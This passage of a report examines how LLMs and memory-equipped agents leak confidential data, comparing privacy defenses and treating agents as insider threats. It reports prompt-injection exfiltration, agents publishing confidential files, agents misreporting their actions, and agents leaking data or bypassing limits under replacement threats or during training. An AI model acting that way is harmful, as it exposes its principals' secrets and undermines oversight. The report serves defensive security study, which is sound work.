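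Szep and colleagues found a weaker link between repetition and memorization. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. How often a name appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

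A difference between the experiments may explain this. The hospital model learned to write a follow-up plan from the rest of the record, so the names appeared in its input but not in the text it had to produce. The researchers suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than how often it appears. Removing duplicates takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but a secret that appears only a few times can still leak. Segal and colleagues add that the method offers no formal guarantee and that new attacks increasingly get around it.

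### How much privacy differential privacy buys

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can contribute to a model's weights. Noor and colleagues extracted no secrets from models they had fine-tuned with DP at ε = 5. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DP on a harder task, hiding whether a record was in the fine-tuning data at all. This matters if, for example, a law firm must keep its clients' identities confidential.

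The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open model, in four ways on six datasets. Their attacker had a comparison model trained in the same way on similar data. The table shows the average membership score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Fine-tuning data | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Different from the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

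A company is thus somewhat more exposed if its records resemble the text the model was pretrained on, even if that text included none of them. The attacker's resources mattered more. A simpler attack that used only the original pretrained model for comparison scored 0.55 on the similar data at ε = 8.

Marek and colleagues conclude that companies need very strong settings, with ε below 0.1, but their own figures at that level are hard to interpret. If chance alone decides which records enter training, and the attacker has no other clue, ε = 0.1 limits the score to about 0.53. They measured 0.64, so the score must partly reflect something else, such as differences between the training records and the comparison records.

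The fine-tuning method also mattered. LoRA trains about a million extra weights and leaves the model's original billion weights unchanged. On GitHub code, LoRA scored 0.60 and full fine-tuning scored 0.83, though both had the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The privately fine-tuned models improved at their new task without getting noticeably worse on unrelated text.

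But a model with better perplexity can be less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an older open model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They had it write articles and checked what share of the claims were correct. Some models trained with differential privacy had better perplexity than ordinary ones but made more false statements.

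| Model | Correct claims on AI topics | Correct claims on science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The AI topics were mostly new to the model, much as a company's internal facts would be. Fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 8 did not improve its accuracy on them. This is a basic problem for a company that wants a model to learn its products and procedures, because differential privacy suppresses any fact that appears in only a few documents, whether or not it is confidential.

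*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When Google prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorized a measurable amount.

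The loss in performance was large. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, though some of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times. For a sequence with seven copies, the limit weakens from a factor of e² (about 7) to e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million).

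### Four defenses compared on hospital records

DP is not the only way to protect a fine-tuned model. Szep and colleagues compared it with three other defenses on the hospital records. Unlearning and preference alignment, which they applied after fine-tuning, took fewer resources than DP or regularization. The three alternatives work as follows:

- **Unlearning** suppresses a sample of names after fine-tuning.
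- **Regularization** discourages memorization of those names during fine-tuning.
- **Preference alignment** shows the finished model pairs of passages, one with names and one with the names masked, and trains it to prefer the masked version.

The attacker supplied the first letter of each name and the 50 tokens before it. The table gives averages over several training runs, except for the original model.

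| Model | Correct names recovered | Task score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never trained on the records | 25 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 0.701 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 0.700 |
| Preference alignment | 31.0 | 0.721 |

The researchers conclude that even the best methods cut direct memorization by only about 40%, but that figure may understate their effect. The original model had not been trained on these patients' data and still got 25 names right, presumably by guessing common ones. Relative to that baseline, differential privacy removed most of the increase that fine-tuning caused.

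Regularization did far worse. In a single run, the regularized model output 6,841 correct names, compared with 91 in the matching run with ordinary fine-tuning, and its task score also fell.

The ranking changed with the size of the model. With 8 billion parameters, again in single runs, ordinary fine-tuning leaked 48 names, DP 50 and preference alignment only 3. Preference alignment scored 0.701 on the task, against 0.739 for ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model may have learned to withhold names that remain in its weights, so a company should repeat the test after any further training. DP can also reduce accuracy sharply on other tasks. On a set of synthetic financial documents, accuracy fell from 87% to 66% at ε = 2, while the number of extracted names dropped only from 3,601 to 3,304.

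### Splitting secrets between two models

Segal and colleagues propose a defense that acts when the model writes its answer. It works as follows:

1. The company divides its records into two halves and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each.
2. For each new token, the software compares both copies with the original model. It keeps the ten most important changes that fine-tuning made in each copy and resets the rest to match the original.
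3. It scores each possible token by the lower of the two copies' preferences for it.

Suppose the billing file is in one half. The copy trained on it gives the correct next digit of a price a high score, but the other copy has not seen the file and has no basis for doing the same, so using the lower of the two scores hides the price. Both copies have learned what a configuration file looks like, so using the lower score preserves that knowledge.

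The researchers tested this on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers. An attacker recovered 73% of the full numbers from an unprotected model and less than 0.1% from the protected one. In separate tests on mathematical abstracts, stories and code, the protected system predicted the next token at least as accurately as the unprotected model. But the unprotected model had trained on only one of the halves, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a company would lose compared with using one model trained on all the data.

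The paper calls the protection provable, but the proof assumes that each secret appears in only one half. If twenty tickets with the same password are spread across both halves, both copies can memorize it. To prevent this, the company would have to know which records share a secret and keep them in the same half. Each answer also requires running three models, and anyone who obtained the weights could query one copy alone.

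### Self-hosted models

A company that hosts its own model doesn't have to rely on a provider's promises about retention, staff access or training, provided that the software doesn't send data elsewhere. This follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

In exchange, the company takes on work that the provider's security team would otherwise do. It has to install updates, restrict access to the logs, protect backups and check that nobody has tampered with the model it downloaded. McKinsey's Lilli and the Sears chatbots show what can go wrong when a company leaves its own AI system's database open. A small firm may well be worse at this work than a large provider. The added work is smaller for a bank that already guards its own data centers.

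Self-hosting also does not reduce risks inside the company. A colleague can still retrieve the price list if permissions are wrong, and a model fine-tuned on support tickets can still leak a password. If the internal model is much less capable than public ones, employees have a reason to return to their personal accounts.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects the billing file in storage and on its way to a server. The server then has to decrypt it so that the model can read it, and at that point an administrator with enough access could copy it from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep this memory encrypted or isolated from the operator. The exchange usually runs as follows:

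1. The processor measures the software that it has loaded and signs a report of the result with a key built into the chip.
2. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the report with the version it expects. This check is called attestation.
3. If they match, it sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected environment can read it.

This could let the engineer's company use a rented server without trusting the staff who run it, but it doesn't make the software inside trustworthy. If the approved program logs prompts or passes them to a training set, the hardware will protect the program while it does so. Somebody therefore has to inspect the code behind the measurement. The hardware also doesn't stop an agent from emailing the file after a prompt injection.

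The customer also has to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware. Attestation gives stronger assurance than a written policy because the customer can check it for each session. But it only confirms which program is running and doesn't measure how often that program leaks data.

### The controls compared

| Control | Route covered | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
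| Ban | Disclosure to AI services | Indirect, from surveys and Italy's national ban | Personal accounts and devices |
| Approved tool | Use under consumer terms | Surveys of use, not of leaks | Staff may keep their personal accounts |
| DLP | Prompts and uploads on managed devices | Vendors' counts of detections | Unknown number of misses |
| Redaction | Names, numbers and passwords in prompts | Published attacks on redacted text | Context that identifies the secret |
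| Permission checks | Retrieval by unauthorized colleagues | Design | Wrong or outdated permissions |
| Removing duplicates | Memorization of repeated documents | Experiments, with mixed results | Secrets repeated in different documents |
| Differential privacy | Leaks from weights | Experiments and a mathematical guarantee | Lost accuracy and repeated secrets |
| Preference alignment | Names in a fine-tuned model's output | Experiments by Szep and colleagues | May only suppress the data |
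| Two-model method | Extraction from a fine-tuned model | Experiments and a conditional proof | Secrets that appear in both halves |
| Self-hosting | Disclosure to an AI provider | Design | The company's own security |
| Confidential computing | Operators reading data in use | Design and attestation | Untrustworthy software and hardware flaws |

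## How assistants and agents with memory change insider threat

A company that controls its prompts, permissions and training data can still lose information through someone it trusts. Security teams call this insider threat, and they have long planned for it assuming that the insider is a person. An assistant that keeps notes for years, or an agent that opens files and sends email, can have the same access as an employee without the limits a person has.

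### What the usual model assumes

The US cybersecurity agency CISA defines insider threat as the danger that an insider will use authorized access, knowingly or unknowingly, to do harm. The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University uses a similar definition that also covers people who used to have access. Security teams usually sort insiders into three groups. A malicious insider might sell the customer list, a negligent one might paste a billing file into a chatbot, and a compromised one might have had a password stolen.

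These definitions depend on access, but the usual ways of catching insiders depend on four facts about people:

- A malicious insider has a motive, such as debt, a grievance or a job offer from a competitor, and colleagues may notice it.
- People remember little. Nobody can recite 500 prices, so a thief has to copy the file, and copying leaves a trace.
- Each person has a login, so a security team can compare what someone did today with what that person normally does.
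- Employment ends on a known date, when the company closes the person's accounts and collects the laptop.

These assumptions were never entirely safe, because colleagues share passwords and companies forget to close old accounts. But they hold often enough for companies to build their monitoring around them.

### How memory weakens those assumptions

Confidential data is partly protected by being scattered across systems. A company might keep a customer's prices in one system, its complaints in another and its contract in a third, and anyone who wanted all of it would have to search all three. An agent that has worked on that customer's account for a year may have notes from all three in its memory.

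Agents also leave secrets in files that people don't expect to hold them. Claude Code saves commands that a user has approved so that it doesn't have to ask again, and some of those commands contain passwords. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public code repositories. Radware's *The New .env* examined files in which developers write standing instructions for an agent. In two thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through such a file, the credential appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so a company that checked only its setup guides would have missed it.

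Memory also lets an agent state conclusions that nobody entered, as assistants did in the MemJoin experiment. A human analyst can draw the same kind of conclusion. But companies restrict access to documents, and a new conclusion isn't in any document and has no confidentiality label until somebody writes it down.

Notes can outlast the job or project that produced them. An engineer who leaves will forget most of a price list within months, but a saved note stays exact. If the engineer once told one of the company's own agents that it could send billing files to a contractor, the agent's note of that permission may still guide it after both the engineer and the contractor have left.

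Many agents have no login of their own. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) explains that a coding agent on a laptop runs as its user and can open every file and reach every server that the user can. Agents that employees build inside customer databases and project trackers also often run on those employees' credentials and bypass the usual identity controls. This finding, reported in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026), comes from Nudge Security, which sells tools for finding such agents. Most people use only a small part of the access they have, but an agent can search all of it in minutes.

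When an agent uses an employee's account, it is harder to establish who did what. Suppose a log shows that an engineer's account sent a billing file to an outside address at 2:14. The engineer may have sent it or told an agent to send it. The agent may also have followed an instruction on a web page or acted on a note it saved in March.

Borrowed permissions and blurred identity are problems even for agents that keep no memory between sessions. Memory makes blurred identity worse because something the agent stored months earlier may cause an action. The other three changes come from memory and also affect assistants that never take actions.

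### An employee leaves with work details in a personal assistant

Suppose that for two years the engineer has used a personal assistant account for work. On the last day, the company closes the engineer's email and collects the laptop. The assistant still has notes on the billing system, the first customer's 20% discount and the colleague who approves exceptions. Three months later, at a competitor, the engineer asks for help with a proposal to the same customer, and the assistant suggests a price just below the former employer's.

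The usual warning signs would not have appeared. Companies watch for large downloads in the weeks after someone resigns, but here the data left in small pieces over two years, mostly before the engineer thought of leaving. The engineer may not have meant to take anything, and the new employer may have used a competitor's trade secret without knowing.

Courts generally let people take their skills and experience to a new job, but not an employer's trade secrets. An exact written note of a discount looks more like a copied document than experience, so the engineer would have trouble arguing that it was just something learned at work. The old employer would have to find out about the note before it could make a claim.

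Estimates of how much AI use goes through personal accounts differ widely. Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, found that 32.3% of ChatGPT use and 24.9% of Gemini use did. LayerX, which sells browser monitoring, put the figure at 67% of all AI interactions, according to Tom's Guide's *Employees are unknowingly leaking company secrets through ChatGPT, new report warns*. The two companies measured different services among different customers. Neither figure measures how many people change jobs with confidential notes in an assistant, or how often those notes affect later work.

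The risk is much smaller if the account belongs to the company, which can then close it and decide what happens to the assistant's notes. But passing the whole memory to the engineer's successor could reveal what the engineer told the assistant about an illness or a dispute with a manager.

### A team agent serves people with different clearances

Suppose a company's finance and sales teams share one agent. A finance manager asks it why a customer's account is losing money, and the agent saves a summary that includes the profit margin. A salesperson later asks why that customer's renewal is taking so long, and the agent uses the summary to answer. Neither employee broke a rule, and the agent had permission to read everything it used.

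Cyberhaven's *Governing the Autonomous Enterprise* warns that agents can pass on information from files their users aren't allowed to open. Checking permissions on those files doesn't prevent this if the agent answers from its own notes.

The software could solve this with a strict rule that shows a note only to people who may read every source it draws on. If 40 people may read the margin report and 60 may read the support history, but only 15 may read both, only those 15 could see a summary that combines them. But a summary of many documents might have almost no permitted readers, which defeats the purpose of a shared agent.

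Without such a rule, the agent has to judge each request, and colleagues can get around its judgment by rephrasing the request. TechRepublic's *‘Agents of Chaos’* describes a study of agents that had persistent memory, email and files. The agents disclosed private data to people who asked for it indirectly, and one agent followed an impersonator's instructions and sent libelous emails to its entire contact list. People got the agents to do this through conversation alone and needed no technical skill.

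Using a more capable model may not reduce leaks. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports that more capable models leaked more in the CI-Work study of workplace agents. This may be because they find and use more of the available material.

### Outside text steers an agent

An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page resembles an employee who falls for a fraudulent email. The agent has legitimate access, but an outsider chooses how the agent uses it.

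Heaton describes a test by the security firm Adversa AI in which GitHub's coding agent, working without supervision, read a single web page. The contents of a file of production passwords reached the testers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. When the software picked the model automatically, users did not see which one they had.

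Criminals have also used AI agents that were already on their victims' machines. Docker, a developer tools company, describes a campaign called s1ngularity, in which malicious software searched each developer's machine for an AI coding agent and told the agent to find credentials. A tampered model, like the one Zhang and Pei built, needs no such software because the harmful behavior is already in its weights.

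Resetting the password, the usual response to a compromised employee account, does not fix an agent with a planted note in its memory. The agent will follow the same note using its new credentials. The company also has to find and remove the note and any summaries based on it.

### An agent discloses data while doing its task

Agents can also leak data when nobody has attacked them and their users' requests are reasonable. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organizations had published on GitHub, a site for storing code. The organizations included a frontier AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies. Glow sells security software for AI on employees' computers.

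Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains how this happened:

1. Developers asked their coding agents to change a program and show reviewers how it looked before and after.
2. The command-line tool that the agents used could attach text to a proposed change but not pictures. A person would have opened a browser and dragged the picture in.
3. The agents created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private proposal.
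4. The developers saw the pictures they had asked for and carried on.

The screenshots included customer billing records and an internal payments console. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a company that monitored only its own GitHub account would have missed it. Password scanners also missed the images because they read only text. Glow counted images that anyone could open, whether or not an outsider did.

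Cyberhaven tested a similar situation in a controlled simulation of a marketing department, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Five AI models each had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal documents, some of them marked confidential, including board materials and customer data.

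Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models disclosed it in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 of those runs they published entire confidential files. That leaves disclosures in 30 of the other two models' 40 runs. The agents often noted during the task that the material was confidential but published it anyway.

Asking a person for approval did little to prevent disclosures. When an agent asked for permission, the researchers had the simulated user tell it to use its own judgment. But even a stricter user who relied on the agent's warnings would have received one in only 18 of the 87 disclosures, because in the other 69 the agent never raised the relevant material with the user. In 54 cases, the agent published before the user had replied.

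Software classified the results, and people checked 29 of the runs. They confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the software's exact classification in 26, so the basic finding looks sound. The 87% figure comes from one invented company, one task and a very permissive user, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents leak data in real offices. The result is evidence about agents that can both read confidential files and publish. The task didn't depend on persistent memory, but memory would give such agents more to disclose.

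Cyberhaven gains from this finding. It launched Agentic Data Security on November 5, the same month the results appeared (Cyberhaven, 2026). The experiment did not include the product, so it does not show that the product would have prevented the disclosures.

Government testers have studied the same kind of task. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, and its South Korean counterpart together ran tests that included an agent responsible for a company's blog and code repository. Among other problems, they found that agents did not always report accurately what they had done.

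Forgetting can cause leaks too. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that a coding assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions and exposed production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system. In a routine code review, an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file read all the variables on the computer instead, including live passwords. Udinmwen blames a lack of institutional memory, since agents ignored earlier warnings.

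This case complicates the argument against memory, because a saved rule such as "never read the whole configuration file" might have prevented most of the ten exposures, though a saved copy of the file would have made things worse. The account also relies partly on the assistant's admission. A language model can produce a convincing but inaccurate confession, so the company should check it against a record of which files the assistant opened. TechRadar, which published the story, files it under NordLayer. NordLayer sells AI Scout, which shows an employer its staff's AI tools, prompts and agents in one place, according to *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

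Such accidents are not rare. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security software, collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. The total includes damage to working systems as well as leaks.

### Agents that act against instructions

The cases so far involve mistakes or outside interference. In its 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic looked for behavior closer to that of a malicious insider. It placed models from several developers in fictional companies, where the models faced replacement or a conflict with their assigned goals. Some models leaked confidential information or took other harmful steps. The situations were contrived, and Anthropic said it had not seen such behavior in real use.

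Later results have been less artificial. OpenAI disclosed six reports of problematic behavior by its own models, which had used leaked access keys, uploaded data publicly and bypassed network limits (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, thinks that seeing similar behavior at several developers suggests it is hard to train away (quoted in Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*).

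Pressure in an agent's instructions can also change what it does. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an AE Studio study in which coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being told that failure would get them replaced. Some agents also gave up secret keys in exchange for offers of help. *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an agent called Cass disclosed confidential information. The article attributes the disclosure partly to bad incentives.

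A company can examine the conditions it creates for an agent, though it can't look for debts or grievances as it might with an employee. For example, it can spot an instruction such as "finish this today or we will switch to another model" in advance and test how the agent behaves with and without it.

### Whether an agent is really an insider

Many security engineers would say that an agent is only a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies have managed these for decades by limiting what each one can do, changing its keys and watching for unusual activity. Cyberhaven advises companies to learn an agent's normal behavior, as they would a service account's, and investigate departures from it. In its white paper, the company calls agents a "risk multiplier, not a new risk category".

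This is good advice about access, because agents with their own limited accounts wouldn't need to borrow permissions, and it would be much clearer who did what. But many agents don't have such accounts today. Agents are also harder to predict than conventional programs. A payroll program makes the same requests every month, so a request to a new destination stands out. A general-purpose agent might contact twenty new websites in a normal afternoon, because its actions depend on what people ask and what it reads. Disabling an agent's service account also doesn't delete the notes it has saved elsewhere.

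Others object to the word "insider" because it suggests that software has intentions. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, answers that CISA, CERT and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) all define the threat by access, not intent. McDaniel compares agents to accidental, negligent and collusive insiders. McDaniel is right about intent, but CISA and CERT wrote their definitions about people, so applying them to software extends them. The article appeared on the blog of GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed passwords.

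The objection is stronger when it concerns blame. Scientific American's article warns that talk of an AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. If an agent publishes a price list, someone gave it the list and the ability to publish. Calling the agent an insider helps in deciding what access it should have, but the term is misleading if it implies that the agent is to blame.

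Agents may also prove easier to watch than people. Software can record every file an agent opens and every message it sends. A company can test an agent on invented secrets before giving it real ones, and can stop every copy at once. None of this works as well on employees, who also have a stronger claim to privacy.

That advantage holds where the company runs the agent and keeps full records. It disappears when employees use personal accounts, and it shrinks when an agent's actions appear under a person's name. Recording an action also doesn't prevent it, and a reviewer who reads the log the next morning can't get back a file that left in 28 seconds. TechRepublic cites a survey by Kiteworks, another security vendor, that found a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points between organizations' governance of agents and their ability to contain them, meaning that many companies are better prepared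 to watch an agent than to stop it.

### What organizations should change

**Access rights.** Each agent should have its own identity and only the access its current task needs. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper requesting comment on how organizations should identify agents, authorize their actions and trace those actions to a responsible person. The paper sets no requirements. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists the abuse of identity and privileges among its ten main risks for agents and advises companies not to give agents more autonomy than a task requires.

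Permission to read should be separate from permission to publish. In Cyberhaven's simulation, the agents needed internal figures to write the report, but they did not need permission to publish any file on a public site. Ordinary software could have held each report until a person had seen its exact contents. McDaniel recommends fixed checks of this kind before an agent acts, and isolated environments that limit what the agent can reach.

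**Memory boundaries.** A company should decide whose notes an agent may combine before it decides how long to keep them. Separate memories for each team, for example, would have kept the margin from the salesperson. Passwords should not be in memory, so the company should scan agents' instruction files and saved approvals for them, just as it scans its code. OWASP treats memory poisoning as a separate risk, which is a reason to record where each note came from.

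**Departures.** NIST's general catalog of security controls tells organizations to disable a departing employee's access, revoke credentials, hold an exit interview, recover property and keep access to the information that the person controlled. Agents add several tasks to that list:

- Find every agent that runs on the person's credentials, then stop it or give it a new owner and its own account.
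- Review the standing permissions that the person gave to agents, such as the approval to send files to a contractor.
- Ask in the exit interview about work details in personal assistants, and get written confirmation that the person has deleted the chats as well as the saved memories.
- Retire agents too. When a project ends, revoke the agent's credentials and delete its notes, unless the company has a legal duty to keep them.

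A company usually can't verify what someone deletes from a personal AI account. Giving employees an approved assistant with good memory when they start will probably protect confidential data better than asking about their personal accounts when they leave.

If a log names only the engineer's account, investigators can't tell from it who sent the billing file. A useful log would need at least the following details.

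| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The person and the agent, separately | The engineer; the billing agent | Whether a person or software acted |
| The request | "Fix the billing error" | Whether the action went beyond the task |
| The model and its version | The model that the software picked | Whether a weaker model was responsible |
| Outside text and saved notes in the input | A web page; a note from March | Whether something else steered the agent |
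| The action and its destination | An email to an outside address | What left the company, and where it went |
| The approval | None | Whether anyone had a chance to stop it |

The log should record the agent's actions directly instead of relying on the agent's account of them, because the Singaporean and Korean testers found mismatches between the two. The log will also contain confidential data, so it needs restricted access and its own deletion date.

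Developers and customers disagree about who is at fault when an agent leaks data. GitHub declined to treat Adversa's finding as a vulnerability and pointed to the user's own choice. That position is hard to apply to a user who couldn't see which model was running or that a file had left. Customers also have little information to help them choose. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, of the agents surveyed in the AI Agent Index, there is published safety documentation specific to the agent for only four.

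If an agent publishes the price list, the customer will complain to the engineer's employer, because the employer promised confidentiality. The employer should therefore name an owner for each agent before it starts work. That person needs the authority to limit the agent's access, inspect its memory and shut it down, because someone who is blamed for a leak but lacks these powers can't prevent the next one.
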